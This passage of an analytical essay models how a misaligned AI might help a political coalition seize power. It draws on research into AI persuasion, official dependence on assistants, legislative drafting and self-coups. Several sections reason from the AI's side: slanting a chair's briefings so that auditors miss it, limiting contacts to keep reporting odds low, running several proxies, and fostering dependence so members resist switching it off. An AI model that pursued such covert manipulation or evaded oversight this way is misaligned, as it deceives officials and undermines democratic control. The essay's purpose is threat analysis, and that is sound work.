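Producing more arguments, which worked well on the public, could backfire with officials. Good Authority's *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs* describes an experiment in which Danish local politicians compared a public and a private provider of a service. They received one, three or five pieces of evidence, all favoring the same provider. More evidence made the politicians rely more on what they already believed, although the researchers had expected it to overcome political bias. Christensen and Moynihan, in *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, found that politicians who had to justify their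 judgments also relied on prior attitudes, and that they were harder to correct than the public.

These politicians were reading figures on a page, whereas an AI in conversation could find out what a particular politician objected to and answer that. It could also avoid subjects on which she had a fixed position. Few members have strong feelings about the procedure for replacing a returning officer, and a coalition can do a lot of damage with such procedures. Persuading members to support a constitutional amendment is much harder, because every member will know their party's position on it.

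An AI could also reach politicians through their constituents, or by posing as constituents. In Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner describe sending 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators in 2020, some written by students and the rest by GPT-3, an early language model. Legislators answered the GPT-3 emails only about two percentage points less often. A few caught mistakes, such as a "single father" named Rebecca. Today's models would make fewer such mistakes, but the experiment measured replies, which take an office very little effort, and not votes.

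### When influence looks like ordinary advice

Some officials already use AI in their work. Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) reports that more than 60 percent of the US federal judges who answered a survey had used an AI tool in their judicial work. Only 112 of the 502 judges approached answered, and fewer than a quarter used AI daily or weekly, according to LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026). *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* reports that the British member of parliament Tom Tugendhat has criticised colleagues for drafting speeches with ChatGPT.

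A single AI assistant can reach many of a country's judges at once. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) describes a trial of JudgeGPT, an assistant built for Pakistan's trial courts. The trial involved 1,559 judges, about half of the country's trial judges, and the researchers gave two of three randomly chosen groups access. When judges were also trained to use the tool, a typical level of access was associated with a 6.3 percent rise in the number of cases a district resolved. The judges mostly asked it to explain legal concepts and help with drafting, and more of the text in their opinions appeared to be AI-generated. The researchers found little sign that the opinions had become more biased on gender or religion.

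The JudgeGPT trial shows that hundreds of officials can take up the same adviser within months, willingly and for good reasons. A misaligned AI in that position would not need to approach the judges, because they would bring it their questions. The trial cannot show whether the judges would have noticed JudgeGPT pushing them in a particular direction, because nobody had designed it to do so.

Overwork among officials would help a misaligned AI persuade them. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises older research in which pilots, doctors and soldiers were especially likely to skip checking a machine's advice when they had a lot to think about. Officials who are used to AI models inventing facts may also mistake a deliberate distortion for another such error. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) tested commercial models as advisers on Romanian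 bills and concluded that invented facts were a bigger danger than a steady political slant.

Covert persuasion may not achieve much, though. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 US voters an AI assistant for everyday use. For eight weeks, some of them had an assistant that slipped in arguments against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, when these fit the conversation. By the end, their opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation moved other participants' opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

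The hidden arguments failed partly because the assistant had few chances to make them. It raised basic income in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and four in ten users never saw it mentioned. A committee chair asks about legislation every day, so an assistant would have more chances to influence her. In a smaller test closer to her situation, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with an assistant that gave some of them a balanced account and others a favourable one. The favourable account moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, about half the effect of open persuasion. A slanted answer to a question somebody has asked may therefore be much more effective than a hint in a conversation about something else.

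### The chance that somebody reports it

Each additional person an AI tries to influence might report it. If each person does so with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* people reports it is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. Even if only one person in 200 would report an approach, an AI that approached 500 people would have a 92 percent chance of being reported.

| Chance that one person reports | 22 people approached | 88 people approached | 500 people approached |
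|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 8% | 39% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 36% | 92% |
| 2% | 36% | 83% | Over 99.9% |

The AI would prefer to approach only the 22 members it needs, as in the left-hand column, but it could do so only if it knew in advance which 22 would agree. If one in four agreed, it would have to approach all 88 members to get 22 votes. If it approached 500 people, the chance of any report would stay below 10 percent only if each person's chance of reporting it was less than about one in 4,700.

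People do not decide independently. A member who feels uneasy may ask a colleague whether the assistant has been odd lately, and if the colleague has vague doubts too, they may make a complaint. Members may also all dismiss their doubts for the same reason, for example because the party leadership likes the assistant.

One report may not be enough to make the authorities act. If they would act only after three, then with 500 people and a reporting rate of 0.5 percent, the chance of getting enough reports is 46 percent, about half the chance of getting at least one. The authorities would be even less likely to act if one member told her whip, another told a journalist and a third told the company's helpdesk, because nobody would know there had been three reports.

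The credibility of a report would depend on what the AI had done. A saved message containing a threat, a bribe or a request for secrecy would be hard to explain away, as would transcripts showing that the AI had promised two members opposite things. The committee chair in the invented example would have much less evidence. Every sentence in her summary was true, and a complaint that her assistant had left out the best argument for a bill would sound like a complaint about any hurried briefing. She would also have to work out what was missing, even though she had asked for the summary because she did not have time to read the bill.

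Auditors could learn more by comparing many briefings than by reading one. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion must appear somewhere in a chatbot's output, so outsiders could repeatedly ask it the same questions and look for a slant. This would work best on a public chatbot that gave everyone similar answers. An assistant that had worked with the chair for two years might slant its answers only for her, and an auditor using a new account would not see the slant. Auditors would need the logs from officials' own accounts, which legislators and judges may have good reasons to keep confidential.

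An AI could lower *q* by being subtle, but it would probably be less persuasive. The openly persuasive conversation about basic income moved opinions about ten times as far as the eight weeks of hints, but it also had about twelve times the effect on people's sense that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. Users still noticed the hints to some extent, and were slightly less willing to recommend the assistant. However, people who notice persuasion won't necessarily report it. The open conversation changed people's minds even though they could clearly tell what the chatbot was doing.

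### Whether rivals would adapt

A common objection is that people who compete for power are used to being manipulated and would respond. Politicians talk to each other, change advisers and copy whatever is working for the other side, whereas software with a security flaw stays vulnerable until somebody repairs it. Most politicians reached office by outlasting other persuasive people. If one faction began winning votes that nobody could explain, its rivals would want to know why and would have staff, money and friendly journalists to help them find out.

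This objection is more convincing if it assumes that rivals would stop trusting the AI, rather than learn to argue as well as it does. Debaters in the experiments gained little from studying the AI, so rivals probably could not learn to match it. Legislators already distrust lobbyists, and the same facts that may have worked coming from a staffer did nothing when they came from an advocate. If officials came to see the assistant as a party with interests of its own, it would lose the staffer's advantage and keep only the lobbyist's. But they would need some reason to change their view, and by then their offices might be hard to run without it.

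Opponents can also change which signals they rely on. In 2017, campaigners sent an American regulator millions of automated comments on internet rules. According to Brookings, the government spotted the manipulation easily because only 6 percent of the 21.7 million comments were unique. A modern AI could make every comment different, so counting duplicates would no longer work. Kreps and Kriner suggest that legislators pay less attention to the volume of mail and more to polls and town meetings, where constituents are harder to fake.

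Those who still expect an AI to succeed reply that it could help several politicians at the same time, such as an ambitious minister, an opposition leader and a popular mayor, then put more effort into whichever was doing best. Lenin failed for years before a war gave him his opportunity, and an AI could wait for a crisis with several candidates ready. Rivals who adapted to one of these politicians might turn for help to another whom the AI was also backing.

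Using more proxies would raise the AI's chance of gaining power, but also its chance of being discovered. If each of five proxies independently had a 10 percent chance of reaching power, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 41 percent. But if each also had a 20 percent chance of being exposed as the AI's proxy, the chance of at least one exposure would be 67 percent. The harm to the AI's plan would depend on whether investigators could trace the other proxies from the one they had caught. Little would connect five politicians who merely used a popular assistant, but if all five had received money or secret instructions from the same source, one careless aide could expose the whole group.

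Having several proxies is also less useful for changing a constitution than for winning office. The coalition in the example needs 134 members to vote for the same text on the same day, and politicians who have spent years competing with each other may refuse, even if the same AI advises them all. The AI could try to bring them together at the end, but it would have to ask openly for something that each of them had a reason to refuse.

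## Keeping supporters persuaded through constant contact

Even if the AI in the invented example found 22 opposition members to back a constitutional amendment, it would have to keep their support until the vote, and keep the support of the coalition's voters until the next election. But when an AI changes somebody's opinion in a single conversation, most of the change is gone within a year.

### How fast the effect of one conversation fades

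*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the experiments in which AI beat canvassers and champion debaters, has the longest follow-up so far. In September 2026 the researchers invited all the participants back, and 2,782 of them rated the same policy proposals again, typically ten months after their conversation. The AI's effect on these people's opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

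People in the charity experiment received another £1 and could again give some of it to Save the Children. About four and a half months after the conversations, the researchers could no longer detect any effect of either the AI or the canvassers on giving.

At the follow-up, the AI had kept 14 percent of its effect, compared with 5 percent for the humans. There was some reason to expect the AI's influence to fade faster. Its messages were long and arrived almost at once, which left people little time to think of objections, and opinions formed without much thought tend not to last. The researchers had not registered the follow-up in advance, so it deserves a little less weight than the original experiments.

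If an effect shrinks by the same proportion every month, it has a half-life. Falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 in ten months implies a half-life of

10 × ln 2 / ln(12.9 / 1.9) ≈ 3.6 months.

The remaining effect could plausibly be anything from 0.4 to 3.3 points, which would put the half-life between two and five months.

Earlier follow-ups suggest that the decline is less even than this. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained one month after people had discussed politics with GPT-4o. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on an experiment about election candidates, reports that roughly one third remained after a month. Velez and colleagues found that the effect of an assistant's favourable account of social media had dropped from 0.168 standard deviations to 0.101 after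 three weeks. But in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that people who had talked to an AI about a conspiracy theory doubted it just as much two months later.

| Follow-up | Time since conversation | Share of effect left | Share left if the half-life were 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues, social media | 3 weeks | 60% | 88% |
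| Hackenburg and colleagues, political issues | 1 month | 36–42% | 83% |
| *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, candidates | 1 month | About 33% | 83% |
| Costello, Pennycook and Rand, conspiracy theories | 2 months | About 100% | 68% |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, political issues | 10 months | 14% | 15% |

No single half-life fits the political results. If 39 percent of the effect survived each month, about a thousandth of a point would be left after ten months, but the researchers found 1.9 points. More probably, over half the effect disappears in the first few weeks and the rest fades slowly, with a half-life of about six months. The donations fit this pattern too. The AI originally raised about 15 pence more per person than the canvassers. With a steady half-life of 3.6 months, roughly 6 pence of that lead should have survived to the follow-up, but the researchers'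 margin of error allows at most 5.

If some people forgot the conversation within days while others changed their minds for good, the average effect would drop quickly and then slowly. Old governments can look sturdier than new ones for a similar reason, because the fragile ones fall early. But the experiments also used different models and issues, which may explain part of the mismatch.

### What repeated conversations could hold up

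An AI can talk to the same person repeatedly. If each conversation adds *b* points and a share *r* of the total remains until the next one, the effect just after each conversation approaches *b* / (1 − *r*). With monthly conversations, *b* = 12.9 and a half-life of 3.6 months, *r* is 0.826 and the formula gives 74 points.

That is impossible for most people. A voter who started at 40 on a scale from 0 to 100 would end up at 114. The AI would also run out of new arguments well before a person reached the end of the scale, and the person's remaining doubts would be the ones it had already failed to answer. A more realistic version limits how far anyone can move. Suppose the limit is 30 points and each conversation covers 43 percent of the remaining distance, so the first still moves the person 12.9 points. The effect just after each conversation then settles at 12.9 / (1 − 0.57*r*).

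| Time between conversations | Effect just before each conversation | Effect just after |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 27 points | 28 points |
| One month | 20 points | 24 points |
| Three months | 11 points | 19 points |
| One year | 1 point | 14 points |

A monthly conversation would therefore maintain most of the achievable support, and a weekly one would add little. The fast-then-slow pattern gives almost the same result for monthly contact, with 19 points before each conversation and 24 after. If the conversations stopped, 4 to 7 points would remain ten months later.

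The ceiling of 30 is an unproven assumption, and so is the idea that the tenth conversation works as well as the first, apart from the shrinking distance. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* leaves the effect of repeated conversations to future research. The closest thing to a test suggests that more contact may not help the AI. In the eight-week experiment on basic income, Velez and colleagues compared users whose habits gave the assistant many openings with users who gave it few. The first group had 1.9 conversations containing a persuasive hint, against 0.8 in the second, but their opinions moved no further. Weekly surveys didn't show the effect building up either. However, both groups had few such conversations, and the hints were short, with a median of 54 words against 212 in the openly persuasive conversation.

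It may also be hard to get ordinary voters to keep talking to an AI. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) asked Italian adults to debate one topic, such as climate change, with an AI once a week for four weeks. Of the 2,644 who registered, 814 finished all four conversations. People also seldom bring up elections unprompted. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, an AI company, showing that elections and voting made up about 0.5 percent of US conversations with its assistant, Claude, in late September 2026. Politics, public policy and social issues together made up 5.75 percent. At that rate, someone who had ten conversations a week would touch on these subjects two or three times a month, which is enough for the monthly row in the table. But this is an average across many people who never discuss politics and some who discuss it constantly, and the second group tend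 to have firm opinions already.

### An adviser that is always there

Officials are easier to keep in contact with because they need help with their work. In the invented parliament, the committee chair might ask her assistant for a summary on Monday, a reply to an angry constituent on Tuesday and a speech on Thursday. The assistant never has to raise AI regulation, because the subject already comes up in her work. It remembers which argument she found weak last month, so it can answer a doubt before she mentions it to a colleague. Once she has given the speech, she also has a public position to defend.

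Memory seems to improve an AI's arguments less than one might expect. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models personal information about the people they were trying to persuade, and this increased persuasion by less than half a point on average. Memory would probably help a misaligned AI mainly with timing, by showing which supporters were wavering and when.

People warm to an AI adviser they use repeatedly. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a language model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. Over five days, they came to see the model as more competent and useful, felt closer to it and became more willing to take its advice, whether or not it had access to earlier conversations. In two of the three groups, people also became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. This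 did not happen in the group whose model was given their answers to a long questionnaire, perhaps because a model that repeats survey answers seems less like a friend. The effects were small, and since every group talked to an AI, some of the change may have come from answering the same questions five days in a row.

Longer studies have examined dependence on chatbots. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) summarises a four-week experiment from 2025 by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in which people who trusted the chatbot more at the start tended to become more dependent on it. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that people can slide into relying on AI for emotional support through routine use. It draws on a 28-day study with OpenAI in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults who were dependent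 on chatbots used them more often, and participants linked the constant need for a chatbot to distress when it was unavailable. They attributed dependence partly to efficiency and the habit of delegating tasks.

Some members of parliament use AI to save time and delegate work. The member for Northampton South, in PoliticsHome's *I use AI as an MP*, describes receiving more than 500 emails a week and defends using AI to cope. Others avoid it altogether, according to PoliticsHome's *MPs Are Divided Over Whether They Should Use AI*. Holyrood's *AI use is on the up by MPs* (2026) reports a study of motions in the UK Parliament which found that members' use of AI had quadrupled in four years. None of these members had disclosed it. They have a motive not to, since *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) cites a survey in which nearly half of UK respondents did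 not support parliamentarians using AI assistants.

The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the world organisation of national parliaments, sees the same thing elsewhere. Preliminary figures in IPU's *Implementing AI in parliaments* show that 88 percent of parliaments use AI. A parliament that uses it only to transcribe debates would presumably count, so the figure is a poor guide to how many members take advice from it. The finding that use is often informal and undeclared, with some members buying their own tools, is more worrying. IPU's *Transforming Parliaments webinar series* (2026) describes members and staff using commercial products before any rules are in place. Without a record of which assistant each member uses, nobody can tell how many members share one.

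Personal agents could keep the AI in even closer contact with its supporters. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, a Fortune article from December 2026, describes OpenAI's Dots, which can send email and buy things through a user's accounts without waiting for a request. According to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, Meta's chief executive said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Muse, its rival agent, in a month and a half. If a minister's agent handled her mail, it would see a colleague's doubts about the coalition as soon as she did and might draft her reply.

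### Why biased human advisers have not taken over

Politicians have long taken advice from people with their own agendas. In 1942 Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, estimated that bombing could make about a third of the German population homeless. Two other government scientific advisers, Henry Tizard and Patrick Blackett, thought his figures were five or six times too high. Cherwell won the argument, and his bad estimate supported a policy that killed a great many people. But he never came close to controlling Britain, and he left office with Churchill after the 1945 election.

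Generals exaggerate threats and industry experts play down risks, and democracies have mostly survived both. On this view, an AI adviser with a hidden bias would be one more source for ministers to discount. It would lead them to make some worse decisions, as biased human advisers already do.

The comparison is reassuring only if the limits on Cherwell would also apply to an AI. Tizard and Blackett could check his calculations because they did not rely on him for their own. He advised one prime minister and left office when that prime minister did. A popular AI assistant could brief the minister, her critics and the officials who check her figures, and it would still be in use after the election.

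Suppose each of the 200 members in the invented parliament has a separate human adviser, and each adviser has a 20 percent chance of giving misleading advice on a particular bill. About 40 members will get bad advice, and the chance that a majority will is practically zero. If one AI with the same 20 percent chance advises all 200 members, the whole chamber will get the same bad advice on about one bill in five, with no other adviser to contradict it.

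Real advisers are less independent than this. They read the same newspapers and went to the same universities, so they sometimes all make the same mistake. Real parliaments also use AI systems from several companies, and those systems may not share a slant. A single shared adviser also has one advantage, because investigators would need to find its fault only once.

The objection also depends on how much of the thinking officials still do for themselves. Churchill could not redo Cherwell's statistics, but he could see that two eminent scientists disagreed with Cherwell. A minister today can usually follow a bill well enough to notice when a summary makes no sense. If AI advisers became so much better than people that ministers could no longer judge the advice, or find a human who could, we could learn very little from the long record of surviving biased experts. The objection is therefore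 strong against AI as most officials use it now, but weakens as they hand over more of their work.

### How long contact could keep a coalition going

Among voters, constant contact would mostly delay the loss of support. In the calculation above, support lasts as long as the conversations do and mostly disappears within a year after they stop. A coalition that depends on this support has not consolidated its power, because a good opposition campaign or a bad winter could still end it. A twenty-point gain in agreement with a policy would also not mean an equal gain in votes, because people judge governments by prices and hospitals as well as by arguments.

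But the coalition may only need to delay the loss of its voters. If they would otherwise drift away in the first year, and monthly conversations keep enough of them for four years, the coalition has as much time as Orbán took to secure the courts and the election rules. Once it has secured them, it can lose those voters and still stay in power.

Pushing harder can put users off. Velez and colleagues found that users of the assistant that slipped in hints about basic income were slightly less inclined to keep using it, although they had sent about as many messages as everyone else. An AI that lost its users would lose the contact its support depended on. It would do better to save its stronger persuasion for the weeks before an election or a crisis in which supporters might waver.

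Constant contact could also make officials dependent on the assistant. A member who no longer believes what it tells her about regulation may still need it to answer 500 emails a week, and so be reluctant to vote to switch it off. Her support would then rest on dependence, which does not fade between conversations as an opinion does. A coalition could keep its members this way well after it had stopped convincing them. The evidence that this would happen is thin, since the studies of dependence lasted a month at most and none of them followed officials.

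Parliaments could suspend a suspect assistant, but a short suspension would not undo much. After a long period of monthly conversations, a month without them would lower the persuasive effect only from about 24 points to 19 or 20, and by then most offices would be asking for the assistant back.

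## Which steps of consolidation an AI could speed up

An AI that kept a coalition's supporters loyal would give the coalition more time to entrench itself, and might also help it finish sooner. Much of the work is desk work that an AI might speed up, such as planning the steps, writing the laws and reading the files of possible judges. The rest is mostly waiting for parliament to vote, for posts to fall vacant or for people to agree, and an AI could do little to shorten that.

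### Desk work and waiting

Consolidation involves at least seven tasks, and nearly all of them mix the two.

| Task | What an AI could do faster | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Study what past rulers tried and look for legal loopholes | Getting the coalition's leaders to agree on a plan |
| Drafting laws and orders | Write the text and the legal justification | Checking the text and getting ministers to sign it |
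| Vetting appointees | Read every candidate's rulings, speeches and posts | Waiting for vacancies and for candidates to accept |
| Bargaining for votes | Talk to every member at once and draft compromises | Members making up their minds |
| Passing measures | Prepare speeches and answers to amendments | Readings, quorums, public consultations and referendums |
| Replacing staff | Choose whom to dismiss and train their successors | Notice periods, appeals and recruitment |
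| Securing obedience | Check whether officials have carried out orders | Officials deciding whether to obey |

An AI would probably save the most labour in vetting. Erdoğan's government dismissed about 4,000 judges and prosecutors after the 2016 coup attempt. If it takes 20 hours to read one judge's record carefully, one person would need 40 years to read 4,000 records, and copies of an AI could do it in an afternoon. But however quickly the vetting is done, a president can appoint a judge only when the court has an empty seat.

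The evidence that AI could speed up consolidation is strongest for drafting. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with a version of Google's Gemini. Complex rules can take months or years to write. The department's chief lawyer said that Gemini should produce a draft in 20 minutes, and that a rule should go from idea to ready for White House review in 30 days. Even in this ambitious plan, Gemini's 20 minutes are a tiny part of the total, and the 30 days end before the public sees the rule.

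The draft may also need a lot of fixing. At a demonstration for the department's staff, Gemini produced what looked like a proposed regulation but seemed to lack the regulation's text. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) reports that lawyers who prepare bills for the US Congress say fixing an AI-drafted bill takes longer than drafting one themselves. Better models should reduce this problem. A coalition in a hurry could also use the draft without fixing it. The department's lawyer told colleagues that they did not need "even a very good rule", only one that was good enough.

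Carelessness is legally risky, though, because US agencies must consider the public's comments and explain their decisions. An article in the Yale Journal on Regulation discusses a proposal from Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency to give a person 12 minutes to review each AI-generated plan to cut a regulation. It argues that an agency working this way would have given up its duty to deliberate, which would give opponents grounds to challenge the result.

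Some people want humans to keep making the decisions themselves. Kitson (2026), in *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws*, reports that the Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, has said AI can help to draft amendments but elected members must remain personally responsible for every decision. Legal Theory Blog's *Zamboni on Artificial Intelligence in Legislative Governance* (2026) summarises a similar but more formal proposal, which separates the knowledge work of lawmaking from the judgment of authorised legislators. Keeping decisions with legislators would also slow down a coalition that wanted to hurry, though less so if members approved whatever their AI assistants had drafted.

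### How much time an AI could save

Suppose that consolidation would take a human-run coalition a time *T*. A share *f* of that time is waiting that nobody can compress, and an AI does the rest *s* times faster. The new time is

*T*′ = *T*(*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*).

Computer engineers use the same formula, known as Amdahl's law, to work out how much faster a program will run on extra processors.

If *T* is 18 months, which is how long Hitler needed, and *f* is one half, the coalition has nine months of desk work and nine months of waiting. An AI that works ten times faster cuts the desk work to 27 days and the total to 9.9 months. Even an infinitely fast AI would still leave the nine months of waiting.

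| Share that is waiting (*f*) | Desk work twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16.2 months | 14.8 months | 14.4 months |
| 50% | 13.5 months | 9.9 months | 9.0 months |
| 25% | 11.3 months | 5.9 months | 4.5 months |
| 10% | 9.9 months | 3.4 months | 1.8 months |

Once the AI is ten times faster than people, further increases in speed save little time, at most another 0.9 months in the 50 percent row. Reducing the waiting from 50 to 25 percent would save four months. A very capable AI would therefore gain more from finding ways around the waiting than from thinking faster.

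A modest speed-up can still let a coalition consolidate power before an election. The hypothetical coalition has 48 months before voters can remove it. If it needs 60 months and half of that is desk work, doubling the speed of the desk work cuts the total to 45 months. If 80 percent of the 60 months is waiting, the waiting alone takes 48 months, so no speed-up of the desk work can bring the total below 48.

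The formula assumes the coalition does one thing after another, but real governments draft the next bill while parliament debates the last one. If lawyers need three months to write a court reform and the seat it concerns won't fall vacant for six, writing the reform in a day saves no time. A party can also do much of its planning and drafting in opposition, before the reversal window opens. In both cases the AI would save less time than estimated in the table.

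Nobody has measured *f*, but comparing Poland with Hungary suggests an upper limit. In *Post–Cold War Democratic Declines* (Aydın-Düzgit, Daly and colleagues, 2019), a collection of short essays, the political scientist Tsveta Petrova writes that Poland's Law and Justice party achieved in two years reforms that took Orbán's party in Hungary close to six. She suggests that Orbán had to invent his methods, whereas the Poles could copy them. If copying explains the whole difference, a ready-made plan could have saved at least two-thirds of Hungary's six years, and *f* was at most one third.

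That would be bad news, because an AI could supply a ready-made plan to anyone. But the comparison is rough, because the two parties did not pass identical reforms, and Orbán had the votes to go faster and may have chosen not to. Law and Justice also never finished consolidating power, and it lost office after the 2023 election.

### How a coalition could shorten the waiting

Most of the waiting comes from rules, which a government can often change or avoid. A leader with no vacancy to fill on a court can enlarge the court, as Chávez and Orbán did. Emergency powers let a government act by decree without waiting for parliament, which is how Erdoğan dismissed so many judges so quickly.

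An American agency normally publishes a proposed rule, invites comments, considers them and then publishes the final version. An AI can sort a million comments overnight, but the agency must still wait for the public to write them. The law lets agencies skip this process without a declared emergency for several reasons, including "good cause", which courts have treated as essentially an emergency exception. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) cites a finding that about 31 percent of the final rules issued between 20 January and 31 July 2025 had skipped the process. Earlier administrations used the exceptions too, so this figure does not measure abuse.

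Some of the waiting for public comments was voluntary. Since 1971 the US health department had invited comments on certain rules even though the law did not require it, and in March 2025 it announced that it would stop. Agencies can also issue an "interim" rule that takes effect at once and accept comments afterwards. Hart-Curran and Kranz cite a study that found agencies never finalised about 60 percent of the interim rules published since the early 1990s.

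Courts can reverse such shortcuts. The Justice Department changed the procedure for immigration appeals in February 2026 without asking for comments first, and a federal court struck down parts of the change within about three months. But as Hart-Curran and Kranz note, many of these measures take effect before any court can review them. A coalition that needed the altered rules for only a few months, for example to get through an election, could get what it wanted even if it later lost in court.

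An AI could also look for existing powers that the government could use more fully. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how small groups might use AI to seize power, notes that governments leave many legal powers partly unused because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a government could enforce tax or licensing laws strictly against its opponents and leniently against its friends. It would need no new laws to do this, so it would not have to wait for parliament.

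A supermajority shortens delays the most because it can rewrite the rules that cause them. El Salvador's president, Nayib Bukele, tried force before he had one. In February 2020, he entered the legislature with about 50 heavily armed soldiers and police to demand approval for a loan, then backed down after the Supreme Court ruled against him. He had to wait more than a year for the election that gave his party two-thirds of the seats. On its first day, in May 2021, the new legislature dismissed the judges of the court's constitutional chamber.

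The invented coalition is 22 votes short of a supermajority. A human leader would usually have to wait for the next election and hope to win more seats. An AI that could persuade enough opposition members between elections would remove that wait, so its skill at persuasion might save more time than its speed at drafting. Amendments are harder to speed up under some constitutions, such as Sweden's, which requires parliament to approve an amendment twice, with a general election in between.

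### Why a fast seizure is risky

A ruler who moves quickly is easier to notice. In the same collection of essays, the political scientists Anna Lührmann and Staffan Lindberg argue that elected leaders turned to gradual methods because openly breaking democratic rules had become riskier. Stolen elections in the early 2000s set off mass protests in several countries. When Yahya Jammeh refused to accept defeat in the Gambia's 2016 election, neighbouring states sent troops and he went into exile. Gradual changes to media law or election boards seldom provoke such a response, although the damage adds up.

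A sudden move also makes it easier for the opposition to coordinate, because everyone knows when to act. South Korea's National Assembly voted down the president's declaration of martial law in December 2024 about two and a half hours after he made it, according to *Making Sense of South Korea’s Senseless Martial Law Declaration*. When a government replaces one judge a year, its opponents have no such clear moment to act.

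Contributors to the collection disagree about how well gradual change hides a consolidation of power. Petrova thinks that Hungary's slower pace lulled people, and that Poland's faster changes provoked stronger resistance. Ken Godfrey, who works on democracy support, objects that nobody was fooled, since European officials had noticed worrying signs in Hungary by 2011. He thinks they failed to prevent the problem partly because the usual penalties are designed for dramatic events such as coups. Godfrey's view seems more worrying for the AI case, because it means that detecting a slow consolidation would not be enough to stop it.

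Fast declines still happen too. In *Disruption or Erosion?*, Walz counted 94 declines that began in democracies since 1900, of which 69 lasted five years or less. More than half of the fast declines that ended in a change of regime have happened since 1989. Walz chose five years as the cutoff partly because it is about the length of an electoral term. He suggests that a ruler can either change the rules before voters get another chance to remove him, or go slowly enough that they see no urgent reason to.

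An AI would let more governments use the quick strategy, but the strategy would be no less conspicuous. Ten changes to court and election law can pass for ordinary politics when spread over four years, but making them all in nine months looks like a power grab, even if each is legal. Attracting attention would be especially dangerous for a misaligned AI, because investigators asking how the government moved so quickly might examine the AI that helped it.

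The riskiest version of the quick strategy is a self-coup. Leaders attempted an estimated 148 self-coups between 1946 and early 2021, 110 in autocracies and 38 in democracies. Estimates of how often self-coups succeed vary between sources.

| Source | Leaders covered | Attempts | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia Times | Democratically elected leaders since 1945 | 46 | More than 80% |
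| Pion-Berlin and colleagues | Dictatorships | 21 | 86% |
| Pion-Berlin and colleagues | Presidential democracies | 7 | 29% |
| Pion-Berlin and colleagues | Parliamentary democracies | 2 | 100% |

The top row comes from a December 2024 Asia Times article by the political scientists John Chin and Joe Wright, who add that only about half of ordinary coups succeed. The other rows come from *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt* (Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze, 2022), which found that four of nine attempts in democracies (44 percent) succeeded.

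The two teams probably differ because they count different things. Pion-Berlin and colleagues require a leader to use or threaten coercion against another branch of government. Chin and Wright's list includes much election interference and many attacks on opposition parties, which may be easier to get away with. Goldsmith's *Power Grabs from the Top* (2024) drew on eight earlier datasets and found 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022, plus another 90 incidents that did not fully meet the criteria. With that many doubtful cases, no success rate deserves much confidence. The success rate for parliamentary democracies, the type in the invented example, is based on two attempts.

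All these rates probably also overstate how well the method works, because leaders tend to try it when they expect to win. Leaders who succeeded could still lose power later. Alberto Fujimori closed Peru's congress in 1992 with the army's help, but a corruption scandal forced him from office in 2000.

Pion-Berlin and colleagues conclude that the military's backing decides whether a self-coup succeeds. In the democracies they compared, every failed attempt except Bukele's lacked that backing. Chin and Wright think open military support helps but is not always decisive, because a leader also needs allies in his party. They found that most self-coups that failed did so when commanders and party leaders deserted, and that only one leader stayed in office for more than a year after a failed attempt. An AI-backed coalition that attempted a self-coup and failed would very likely lose everything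 it had gained by persuasion.

Whether a self-coup is worth the risk depends on how safe the slow route is. A coalition that works gradually and has a 5 percent chance of losing power each year would survive four years 81 percent of the time. That is about as often as self-coups succeed in Chin and Wright's data, so the coalition would gain little by attempting one. If the yearly chance were 20 percent, it would survive four years only 41 percent of the time, and a self-coup would look better even at the lower success rate of 44 percent. This is consistent with Pion-Berlin and colleagues' finding that leaders in democracies tried self-coups when parliament, the courts or the voters were already defeating them. An AI-backed coalition is therefore likely to become more reckless when its opponents are close to removing it.

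### When opponents have AI too

AI would also help the people trying to stop the coalition act faster. An AI could check every new regulation and appointment and point out that five apparently unrelated changes all weaken the election authority. A national newspaper might once have needed months to find that pattern. An AI could also draft a lawsuit against a decree on the day it appears, or help a small campaign group find volunteers in every district.

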